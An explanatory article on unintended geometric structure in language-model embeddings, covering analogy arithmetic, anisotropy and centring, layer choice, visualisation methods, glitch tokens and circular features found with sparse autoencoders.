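# Unintended geometric structure in the embedding spaces of language models

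## What an embedding space is, and when a structure in it is unintended

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, a piece of a word or a whole text inside a language model. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in the embedding space, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in current models. Training sets every coordinate, with nobody placing the points by hand, yet the points often form recognisable shapes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows the names of the months on a circle, historical years along a curve and the US states in an arrangement that follows the map. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports stars and constellations on a sphere. Whether such a shape is "unintended" depends on what one means by the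 word, and partly on which kind of vector the shape appears in.

### From text to vectors and back

A large language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding matrix. This row is the token embedding, and it is the same in every sentence. The table consists of weights, numbers that stay fixed once training ends, so any pattern in it bears on every text the model handles, as Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*. Almost every point in the embedding space belongs to no token, and such a point is called a "noken".

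The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on recent interpretability research, describes the layers as connected by one long channel, the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position. Each vector starts as the token embedding, and every layer takes it as input and adds an update. Attention blocks move information between positions, while the other blocks work within a position. After the last layer, a second table, the unembedding matrix, turns the vector into one score for each item in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. For a three-token vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

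During the main phase of training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the first token came next and 2.41 if the last one did. Training adjusts all the weights, including the embedding table, with the sole objective of lowering the average penalty.

Static word vectors are older and much simpler. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known kind, word2vec, in two versions. One predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. The other, skip-gram, takes a single word and predicts its neighbours, up to ten words away in the paper's experiments. Static models have no stack of layers and give each word one vector regardless of context,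 so in lower-cased text the month "may" and the verb "may" have the same vector. A language model can separate the two. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months' vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer. A static model learns only from co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often pairs of words appear near each other compared with what their separate frequencies predict.

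Text-embedding models, which people use for search, return one vector for a whole sentence or document. Developers usually train these models to place related texts near each other, so that nearness is intended. An arrangement of the months in a circle would be an unintended structure.

### Measuring with points

In an invented two-dimensional example, the word river has the vector (3, 4), stream has (6, 8) and invoice has (4, −3). The ordinary distance from river to stream is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. For river and stream it is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, the maximum, because the two vectors point the same way. For river and invoice it is 0, because the vectors are at a right angle. Two words can therefore be five units apart and still have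 the maximum cosine similarity. The centroid of the three vectors is their average, (4.33, 3).

Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, in decreasing order. The points (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4) stretch along a diagonal, which is their first principal component and accounts for 90% of the variance. The perpendicular direction accounts for the other 10%. Keeping only the first component replaces each pair of coordinates with a single number, about −2.1 for the first two points and 2.1 for the last two. Most of the pictures of circles and maps in this literature come from applying the same operation to thousand-dimensional vectors and keeping two or three components.

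A linear probe is a regression or classifier that an analyst trains to predict some property from the vectors. Suppose the vectors have three coordinates and the property is latitude. Fitted to a set of towns, the probe might come out as

latitude = 30 + 10x₁ + 5x₃,

with no weight on the middle coordinate. For three new towns at (1, 4, 0.4), (2, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 1.6) it predicts 42, 50 and 58. If the true latitudes are 40, 50 and 60, the squared errors add up to 8, where guessing the mean every time would give 200. The usual score, R², is the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for: 1 − 8/200 = 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the mean. Scoring on towns that the fit never used makes this a held-out test. That precaution is essential, because a regression with a thousand coordinates and a few hundred towns can generally fit any labels whatever, random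 ones included. Even an honest high score only establishes that the property is decodable. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, as Hugging Face notes.

A single direction works well for a property like latitude, but not for months, which form a cycle. Researchers call a curve or surface along which a concept varies a feature manifold. Analysts who don't have a property in mind can use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate properties. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them.

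### King, man, woman, queen

The first famous surprising structure in embeddings was found through vector arithmetic. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point whose nearest word is "queen". This is usually taken to mean that the step from man to woman matches the step from king to queen, so that the four words form a parallelogram and the direction of the step stands for the relation. Mikolov and colleagues tested this with 8,869 semantic questions (capitals, currencies) and 10,675 grammatical ones (plurals, comparatives), counting only exact matches as correct. Their best overall accuracy was 65.6%, from 1,000-dimensional skip-gram vectors trained on six billion words of news.

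The search excludes the words in the question, as they mention in a parenthesis. This matters because the search can then return the expected answer even when the four words are nowhere near a parallelogram. Suppose, with invented numbers, that man is at (1, 5), woman at (2, 5), king at (6, 6) and queen at (9, 5). Then king − man + woman = (7, 6), whose cosine similarity is 0.997 with king and 0.980 with queen. King is the nearest word, so the search returns queen only because king is excluded.

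Real vectors behave much like this. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the question words as answers, the nearest word was the starting word (king in this example) in 93% of problems and another question word in a further 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that allowing the question words reduced accuracy on the widely used Google News vectors from 0.74 to 0.21. Excluding these words had also distorted some well-known evidence of bias. "Man is to doctor as woman is to" yields "gynecologist" under the standard code, which cannot return "doctor", but yields "doctor" when the exclusion is lifted.

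Linzen tested whether the arithmetic contributes anything by comparing it with a baseline that ignores two of the three words and returns the nearest neighbour of the starting word. On plurals the baseline scored 0.70, and stepping in the *opposite* direction still scored 0.45, so that category measures little beyond how close "bananas" lies to "banana". Across all categories, though, the arithmetic scored 0.60 in the same vector space and the baseline about 0.24, a gap that closeness to the starting word does not explain.

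Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, ran what looks like the fairest check. For each of forty relations, they measured how parallel the true steps are (France to Paris, China to Beijing), then shuffled the pairs (France to Beijing) and measured again. The shuffled scores form a permutation null, the scores one would get without the correct pairing. The shuffled steps were already somewhat parallel, because countries sit in one region and capitals in another. In several popular sets of vectors, the true steps were more parallel still. The regularity is therefore real but much weaker than the king and queen story suggests, and the standard test is a poor way to measure it. They also found that real steps are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so the sum lands far from every word in the vocabulary, and the starting word is only the least distant.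 This distance isn't visible in two-dimensional pictures, including the one above.

### What "unintended" can mean

People call a structure unintended when the training objective never rewarded it, when it is never stated outright in the training text, or when the analyst did not expect it. A structure can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

The claim about the objective is the easiest to defend if it says only that no term in the objective refers to the structure, which is usually true. The penalty for a wrong next token contains no term for circles, and word2vec's objective concerns neighbouring words, with no mention of analogies. It usually goes too far to say that training did not favour the structure, because an objective can favour a shape without referring to it. For word2vec-style models, Karkada and colleagues derive the month circle mathematically from how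 often words appear together, which makes it a predictable result of the objective and the text. Designers can also select for a structure that training does not reward. Mikolov and colleagues say they designed their architectures to maximise accuracy on the vector arithmetic, and so they selected for the parallelograms.

The claim about the text often fails. Encyclopaedias print the coordinates of cities, so a probe that recovers latitude may be recovering something the model read directly. The same is true of stars. When asked directly, gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested, gives coordinates correct to within 1° for over 70% of their objects, so it very likely saw such coordinates in training. They still think the sphere is "likely not a trivial echo of coordinate strings seen in training", since their prompts ask only which objects are near each other.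 Another of their results supports this view. gpt-oss-120b also has the poorest sphere, so a model can recite coordinates accurately without representing the layout well. Text can also carry a layout that no sentence states. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, partly reproduce the arrangement of the sky from word co-occurrences in four astronomy books.

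Calling a structure "absent from explicit training" therefore needs an argument in each case. The most direct test is to delete the explicit evidence and rebuild the vectors. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the resulting month vectors still lay in the right order around a circle. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to place them. They cite a similar result from 2020, in which analogies survived the removal of all sentences containing both words of a pair. Retraining a model with a hundred billion parameters for one such test is expensive, so for large models the argument will mostly have to be indirect.

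Finally, whether a structure is surprising depends on who is looking and when. Word arithmetic was a curiosity at the start of 2013 but soon became a benchmark. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel, using only the token embeddings of language models. Three principal components held 40 to 55% of the variance and resembled the dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity that psychologists have found in human ratings since the 1950s. The models were not trained to produce this structure, but the researchers looked for it because of the earlier work in psychology. Expecting a particular result can also mislead researchers. Nissim and colleagues describe a bias study in which the researchers accidentally ran the reverse of their intended query and still found a stereotype to report among the top answers.

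### Why it matters

Unintended structure is interesting partly because it can show what a model learns from text alone. If a model trained only on text arranges the names of hues in a wheel, it has picked up something about perception from word use, and researchers can use the geometry to investigate how much.

Unintended structure also matters in practice, because anyone who edits a model without knowing its geometry is likely to change more than they meant to. When Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the token embedding of "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also came to associate winter more with kindness. In general, such side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two directions. Research by the AI company Anthropic, which Hugging Face explains, describes a larger structure in the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude models. This component accounts for no more than about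 10% of the variance beyond a random baseline, yet the model relies heavily on it when reporting or reasoning about a concept. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the component changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs from 8 to 6. The component formed during training, without anyone building it into the architecture, and researchers found it afterwards.

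## Choosing and preparing the vectors

A ten-token prompt produces 330 vectors in a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B, with ten token embeddings and ten more vectors after each layer. To test whether the model arranges colours in a wheel, an analyst has to choose one of these vectors, or an average of several, to represent each colour. The vectors usually need some preparation as well, because factors unrelated to colour can dominate the raw similarities between them. Either step can hide real structure or introduce an artefact.

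### Where to take the vectors from

Token embeddings are the simplest choice because they don't require choosing a prompt, layer or position. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that directions among them are also easier to interpret than directions deeper in the model, because each embedding belongs to a known token. The main limitation is that each word has to be a single token. Their study had to drop 59 of its 360 survey words for this reason, even though they were ordinary English words. A study of star or village names would probably lose a much larger share.

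Vectors from the residual stream can represent names of any length and can distinguish the month "May" from the verb. The model also computes with these vectors, so testing whether it uses a structure requires finding that structure in them. Using the residual stream also requires choosing a layer, a position and a prompt.

An analyst who uses a text-embedding model avoids all three. Contrastive learning, the usual way of training these models, pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that this spreads the vectors more evenly over the space, which tends to make their cosine similarities more informative. But a shape in a text-embedding model is weak evidence about a model that generates text, because the two are trained differently.

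In a model that generates text, attention carries information only forwards, so the residual-stream vector at "Alpha" in "Alpha Centauri" contains nothing about "Centauri". The last token of a name is the first position that can represent all of it. The alternative is to average the vectors of all the tokens. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared the last token, averages and coordinate-by-coordinate maxima on thousands of colour descriptions such as "dark green". Averages and maxima gave consistent results, but results from the last token were unstable from model to model.

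### A bare name or a prompt

The best evidence on prompts comes from a study of colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the vectors of 18 common English colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate the differences people see. For each of the 153 pairs of colours, they computed one similarity from the language model and one from CIELAB. They then measured how well the two rankings of pairs agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This method is called representational similarity analysis.

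The paper compared three ways of making the vectors. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.01 on average across its layers when the input was only the colour name. It scored 0.20 when the name appeared in random sentences from the web, averaged into one vector per colour, and 0.19 with 366 templated sentences per colour, like "i have a red skirt". The paper's explanation for the bare name's low score is that BERT had probably never been given a colour word on its own in training.

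Templates scored no better than random sentences here, but they give more control. Each vector reflects both the colour and the sentence around it. If all the colours appear in the same 366 sentences, a difference between the vectors for red and blue cannot be due to red appearing in stories about fire engines. A prompt can also direct the model towards the property of interest, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich's questions about neighbouring stars do.

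The bare-name vectors did contain information about colour. Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map from the vectors to the CIELAB coordinates, and scored it by how much more variance it explained than a map trained the same way on shuffled colours. On this measure BERT averaged 0.73 for bare names, 0.73 for random sentences and 0.75 for templates. A trained map can pick out the few directions that carry colour, whereas a similarity measure uses the whole vector, most of which may have nothing to do with colour.

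### The narrow cone

If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found an average of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, a condition called anisotropy, which makes raw similarities hard to interpret. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the similarities measured in that layer.

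Newer models still have the cone, but its width varies widely. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.9999 (an angle of 0.8 degrees) for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small model that is not a transformer, compared with about 0.99 (8 degrees) for averaged BERT vectors. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six current large models and finds gpt-oss-120b about 60 times as anisotropic as the next. This model also had the poorest star sphere, though that may be a coincidence. Similarity also varies between layers of the same model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) finds that it jumps sharply at the second layer in all the Llama models and then falls, so a correction estimated on one model or layer won't carry over to another.

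Researchers disagree about what causes the cone. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews explanations based on the training objective, the updates that rare tokens receive, and word frequency. It also argues on theoretical grounds that syntax itself favours a low-dimensional arrangement, in which case part of the cone is information and not a defect. The geometry also depends on the stage of training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed the OLMo and Pythia models through pretraining and found that the representations first collapse, then expand into more dimensions, and then compress anisotropically.

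### Subtracting the centroid

The standard first step is centring, which means subtracting the centroid from every vector. Suppose four words have the vectors warm (10, 1), cool (10, −1), hot (10, 4) and cold (10, −4). The first coordinate is the same for all of them, and the second represents temperature. Subtracting the centroid, (10, 0), leaves only the temperature.

| Pair | Cosine similarity before centring | After centring |
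|---|---|---|
| warm and cool | 0.98 | −1 |
| warm and hot | 0.96 | 1 |
| warm and cold | 0.89 | −1 |

Centring changes the nearest neighbour of "warm" from "cool" to "hot". Before centring, the shared coordinate is so large that cosine similarity mostly measures how small the other coordinate is.

The result depends on which words go into the centroid. Without "cold" in the set, the centroid moves to (10, 1.33). "Warm" is now on the cool side of the average, so its similarity is 1 with "cool" and −1 with "hot". Real vectors have more than one informative coordinate and won't flip so completely, but an unbalanced set of words can still distort their similarities. Averaging over a large sample of the vocabulary helps prevent this. Centring changes cosine similarities, but it doesn't affect Euclidean distances, principal components (whose calculation already subtracts the mean) or a linear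 probe with a constant term.

Mu and Viswanath (2017) argued for centring static word vectors in *All-but-the-Top*. In word2vec, GloVe and several others, the centroid was between a sixth and a half as long as the average word vector. After they subtracted it, a few directions still held much of the remaining variance, and a word's position along the top two depended heavily on its frequency. This can mislead anyone looking for maps, because texts mention large cities and bright stars more often than small and faint ones. An apparent ordering by size or brightness could be an ordering by word frequency.

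Mu and Viswanath therefore removed the top components as well, about one for every hundred dimensions. The gains were modest, at 2.3% on average in matching human judgements of word similarity and 4% for sentences. They call the improvement on word similarity consistent across seven datasets, although GloVe's score on one of them fell from 77.0 to 74.4. Performance on word analogies improved by only 0.4%, probably because subtracting one vector from another already cancels what they have in common. For an analyst looking for unknown shapes, deleting top components is riskier than centring, since the shape may lie in the deleted components.

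### A few coordinates that drown out the rest

Sometimes the cone comes from very few coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each of the 768 coordinates contributes to cosine similarity in BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

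A large coordinate does limited harm if it is constant, because it pushes all similarities towards 1 and centring removes it. If it also varies widely, it determines which pairs look similar, even after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this second problem by deleting the top coordinate and recomputing the similarities. In layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, so the other 767 coordinates had hardly influenced which pairs counted as similar. In word2vec, the new similarities explained 99.8% of the variance.

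These coordinates tracked punctuation and a token's position in the text. Setting coordinates to zero one at a time showed that they mattered much less to the models' predictions than to the similarities. The two researchers' remedy is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities then agreed better with human judgements. Earlier work had found that the late layers of these models represent word meaning poorly, but that decline disappeared after standardising, so it was largely an artefact of the similarity measure.

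### Whitening

Whitening goes further and equalises the variance in every direction, leaving no correlation between coordinates. The analyst subtracts the mean from each vector and multiplies the result by Σ^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ.

Whitening can destroy the structure an analyst is looking for. The four points used earlier to illustrate principal components, (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 4), form two tight pairs. The points within a pair are 1.4 apart, and the pairs are more than 4 apart. Whitening shrinks the long diagonal and stretches the short one until the points form a square with sides of length 2, so they no longer form two separate pairs. The problem is worse when there are fewer items than dimensions. If an analyst whitens twelve month vectors using only their own covariance, within the eleven dimensions they span, all twelve end up the same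 distance from one another, whatever shape they had before. The covariance has to come from a much larger sample, such as the whole vocabulary.

When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the correlation between words' positions on scales such as kind to cruel and human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that whitening removes real overlap between the scales, since people who call something soft tend to call it kind too. Whitening does help limit side effects when editing a model, which is what other researchers had used it for. For finding structure, centring is the sensible default, with standardising where a few coordinates dominate. A shape that appears only after whitening, or only without it, needs an explanation.

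### Which layer

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, studied representations of colour, pitch, taste and emotion at every layer of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B. They gave each model a short prompt for each item, took the vector at the last token and computed cosine dissimilarities between the items. They compared these with human data using a rank correlation over all pairs, as Abdou and colleagues did. They also drew a two-dimensional map from each set of dissimilarities and measured how closely the model's map could be rotated onto the human one.

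The match was generally weak in the early layers, best in the middle and weaker again towards the end. At its best layer, Llama-3-8B arranged the colours in a circle much like the human colour wheel. For colour, the match rose and fell once in three of the models, while Qwen-3-4B had a second, brief rise in its deeper layers. Pitch formed an arc in the intermediate layers, which then deformed. Taste appeared earliest and was the noisiest. Its overall map was good, but individual pairs matched poorly. Emotion persisted fairly well into the late layers, so "transiently" in the title describes it less well than the others.

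The weak start is partly due to the set-up. Every pitch prompt ends in "Hz", so before the first layer the last token has the same vector for every pitch, and the vectors cannot be arranged by pitch. The colour prompts end in a code such as #9B081A, whose pieces the model must first combine. The late decline could also be partly an artefact, since Singh and Chopra used raw cosines, and Timkey and van Schijndel had found that a similar decline disappeared when they standardised the vectors.

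Loyola and colleagues, who used verbal descriptions of colours and averaged over tokens, also found a decline. In a test with 122 English descriptions at a time, agreement with CIELAB, on a scale from 0 to 1, peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 depending on the model and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Linear probes for properties such as warm or cool also did best between layers 2 and 10 and then got worse. The outlier problem affects probes much less than cosines, so at least some of the decline is probably real. The early layers gave quite different results. In this test, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all peaked at layer 0, before any processing, although the abstract places the peak in "intermediate layers". Unlike a hexadecimal code, the words "dark green" already carry the colour in their token embeddings.

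The choice of items mattered even more than the choice of layer. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", peaked at only 0.07 to 0.10.

A null result in one layer does not show that a structure is absent. When Abdou and colleagues tested bare colour names, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached a rank agreement of 0.33 in its best layer, the highest they report for any of their three main models, but its average across layers was near zero. Someone who tested a single layer could easily have concluded that RoBERTa has no colour geometry. To argue that a structure is absent, an analyst needs to check all the layers, using more than one prompt and centred vectors.

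Searching every layer creates the opposite risk, because the best of two dozen scores will look good even if they are all noise. One way to reduce this risk is to choose the layer without looking at the labels. Loyola and colleagues suggest using effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the vectors spread over. Across their models and datasets, its layer-by-layer correlation with the quality of the colour geometry ranged from 0.76 to 0.99. It is not yet known whether effective rank works as well for months or maps.

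## Searching for structure without a target

An analyst with thousands of vectors and no particular shape in mind needs a method for finding candidate shapes. A weakness of the available methods is that each returns a picture, a set of clusters or a dictionary of directions even when the data are random. Knowing what a method computes makes it easier to judge which parts of its output to believe.

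### Flattening the cloud

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, so an interesting shape with little variance ends up in, say, components 7 and 8, which few people plot. It also can't unroll a sheet that is rolled into a spiral.

Multidimensional scaling starts from a table of distances between items, so it works on human similarity ratings as well as on vectors. The algorithm places the items on a plane and moves them to reduce the stress, a measure of the mismatch between distances on the map and distances in the table. Three items at distances of 3, 4 and 5 fit exactly, as a right-angled triangle, but four items that are all 1 apart can't fit on a flat map. The arrangement with the lowest stress is a square, whose diagonals falsely suggest two pairs of opposites, and only the high stress shows that the map is distorted.

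t-SNE and UMAP give up on long distances and try to preserve neighbours. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities, with higher probabilities for closer points. It chooses a separate scale for each point, so that points in crowded and empty regions all have about the same effective number of neighbours, a number that the analyst sets. It then moves the points around on a plane until the probabilities there match the original ones as well as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and draws the resulting graph by pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked points apart.

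Both methods show close neighbours well, but the rest of the map is unreliable. The separate scales erase differences in density, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little. A different neighbour setting or random start can cut a ring open or split one cluster into two.

Persistent homology looks for holes in a set of points using a table of their distances, without drawing a picture. It links every pair of points closer than some threshold, fills in each triangle whose three sides are linked, and counts the holes that remain. It repeats this as the threshold grows and records when each hole appears and disappears. For twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, a hole appears at a threshold of 0.52 and disappears at 1.73. A long-lived hole suggests a real ring, while short-lived ones are usually noise. However, one stray point can make a real ring's hole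 disappear much sooner. If the twelve month names formed this circle and the word "month" lay at its centre, the hole would disappear at 1.00, and its lifetime would fall from 1.21 to 0.48.

### Strange strings at the centres of clusters

The k-means algorithm takes a set of vectors and a number of clusters, k. It picks k starting centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For example, with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 and starting centres at 1 and 2, the first round puts only the 1 in the first cluster, and the centres move to 1 and 7.6. The second round separates the low numbers from the high ones, the centres move to 2 and 11, and the algorithm stops.

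K-means can get stuck in a poor solution if its starting centers are badly placed. It also returns k clusters even if the data contain none. With k set to 4, it will cut an evenly spaced circle of months into four arcs of three months each. Three such divisions are equally good, and only one matches the usual seasons.

The best-known discovery from clustering token embeddings with k-means was accidental. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) clustered the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre. Many of the clusters made sense, but the nearest token was often a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" or "cloneembedreportprint". The same few strings recurred across runs, and they rarely belonged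 to the clusters whose centres they were nearest to.

These tokens lay close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, not to the origin as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed. In GPT-J the average token is 1.00 from the centroid, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from it.

That position is enough to explain the odd labels. A cluster's centre is an average, so it lies closer to the overall centroid than a typical member does. Suppose a cluster's centre is 0.5 from the centroid and its members are all 1.0 from the centroid. The members are then typically √(1² − 0.5²) = 0.87 from their own centre, whereas a token at the centroid is only 0.5 away. The same token can therefore be nearest to many centres, although k-means assigns it to one cluster. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) also noticed that the odd tokens were among the nearest neighbours of almost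 any token they tried. A commenter identified this as hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be neighbours of many others.

The tokens also caused strange behaviour. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 seemed to fail on, which left 374 problem tokens. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and the rest as merely confusing, often because they were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty".

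Rumbelow and Watkins suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that these tokens had hardly ever appeared in the models' training data. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web pages, and many of the strings look like usernames, game log entries or field names from online shops. The training text was more selective and may have left such pages out. Rumbelow and Watkins said they had no good argument for why untrained tokens should lie near the centroid.

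Anomalous tokens don't always lie near the centroid. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, Rumbelow and Watkins found them among the tokens furthest from it. "rawdownload" was 3.34 away, compared with an average of 1.84, and the nearest tokens were ordinary ones such as " It" and " That". GPT2-xl was also better at repeating anomalous tokens, succeeding 43 times out of 85, compared with 18 for the smallest GPT-2 and 17 for GPT-J. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, but three models are too few to tell.

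### Detecting under-trained tokens

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used the under-training explanation to detect under-trained tokens. Many models have separate embedding and unembedding tables, so prediction errors never change the embedding of a token that doesn't occur in training. Only weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can change it. The embedding therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its starting value, which is typically small, so a short embedding vector is a useful sign that a token is under-trained.

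Other models, including GPT-2, use the same table for input and output embeddings. Every training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer, which pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose vectors point the same way. A shared direction would also help explain the GPT-2 results, because it groups the odd tokens together without determining how far the group is from the centroid.

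Either measure ranks the tokens by how suspicious they are. Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, and count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

The strongest evidence comes from the open model OLMo v1.7, for which the number of times each token occurs in the training data is available. The measures correlated strongly with these counts, and not only for the rarest tokens. Checking only the top 2% of tokens confirmed 175 of the 191 that were confirmed by checking the whole vocabulary.

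Comparisons between models add to the evidence, leaving little reason to doubt that under-training is the main cause. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary, but its developers trained it on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in GPT2-xl and 200 in GPT-J, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of them in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same text collection to build the vocabulary and train the model, has only 10. Under-training typically affects 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary.

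The length of an embedding doesn't identify unused tokens in every model, because it depends on details of training that developers often don't document. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay, so the embeddings of its unused tokens never shrank, and Land and Bartolo had to use its unembedding table instead.

Later detectors are designed to depend less on any one sign. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) links each token to its nearest neighbours and repeatedly clusters the resulting graph, on the grounds that glitch tokens bunch together. *GlitchMiner* (2024) criticizes methods like these for relying on patterns that may not hold for every model. It instead uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

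The older length test still works on recent models. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* applies it to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and finds about 936 tokens with very short embeddings, which probably never appeared in its training data. GPT-5 shares this vocabulary and has the same weakness. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". *GlitchPatch* (2026) addresses such failures by splitting the affected text into different tokens, without changing the model's weights.

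Too much training on a set of words can also create unintended structure. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) breaks the unembedding table down into its strongest directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of these directions correspond to clusters of ethically troubling words, which the paper attributes to how often those words appear in the training text.

### Circles in a learned dictionary

Researchers usually call the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary "features". For each vector, the autoencoder computes a strength for every feature, with most of the strengths at zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up the active features in those proportions. Training minimises

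(squared error of the rebuilt vector) + λ × (number of active features),

where the constant λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. In practice researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty that gradients can handle. The output is a dictionary that can have many times more features than the vectors have coordinates. Analysts usually interpret each feature by reading the texts on which it is active.

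A sparse autoencoder works best if every concept is a single direction, but a circle of weekdays takes up two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested a simple case by training small autoencoders on points from a circle. An autoencoder with two features had to use both for every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With ten features, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active at each point. A circle in a language model should therefore appear among the autoencoder's features as a group of similar ones, none of which reveals the circle by itself.

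Engels and colleagues used this to search for circles in the smallest GPT-2. They grouped about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters according to the angles between them. For each cluster, they ran many texts through the model and rebuilt the vectors using only that cluster's features, skipping any vector where none of those features was active. They then computed the principal components of the rebuilt vectors and examined pairs of neighbouring components.

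A cluster that spreads over two dimensions might still be two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call it reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. Dog breeds illustrate the other case, because features for different breeds would not normally be active together.

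Two indices measure the two kinds of reducibility in each plane. The separability index is the lowest mutual information, in bits, between the plane's two coordinates across 1,000 rotations. A high index means that no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band across the plane. The band's half-width is a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from its centre line. If two equally common features are never active together, the points lie along two lines, and a band along one line contains at least half of them. On a perfect circle, the best band contains about 22%.

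Engels and colleagues averaged each score over the planes and ranked the clusters by separability × (1 − mixture). The weekdays came 9th out of 1,000, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. In each case the items lay around a circle in the right order. The ranking depends somewhat on how the two scores are combined, and another method put the weekdays 8th, the years 12th and the months 105th.

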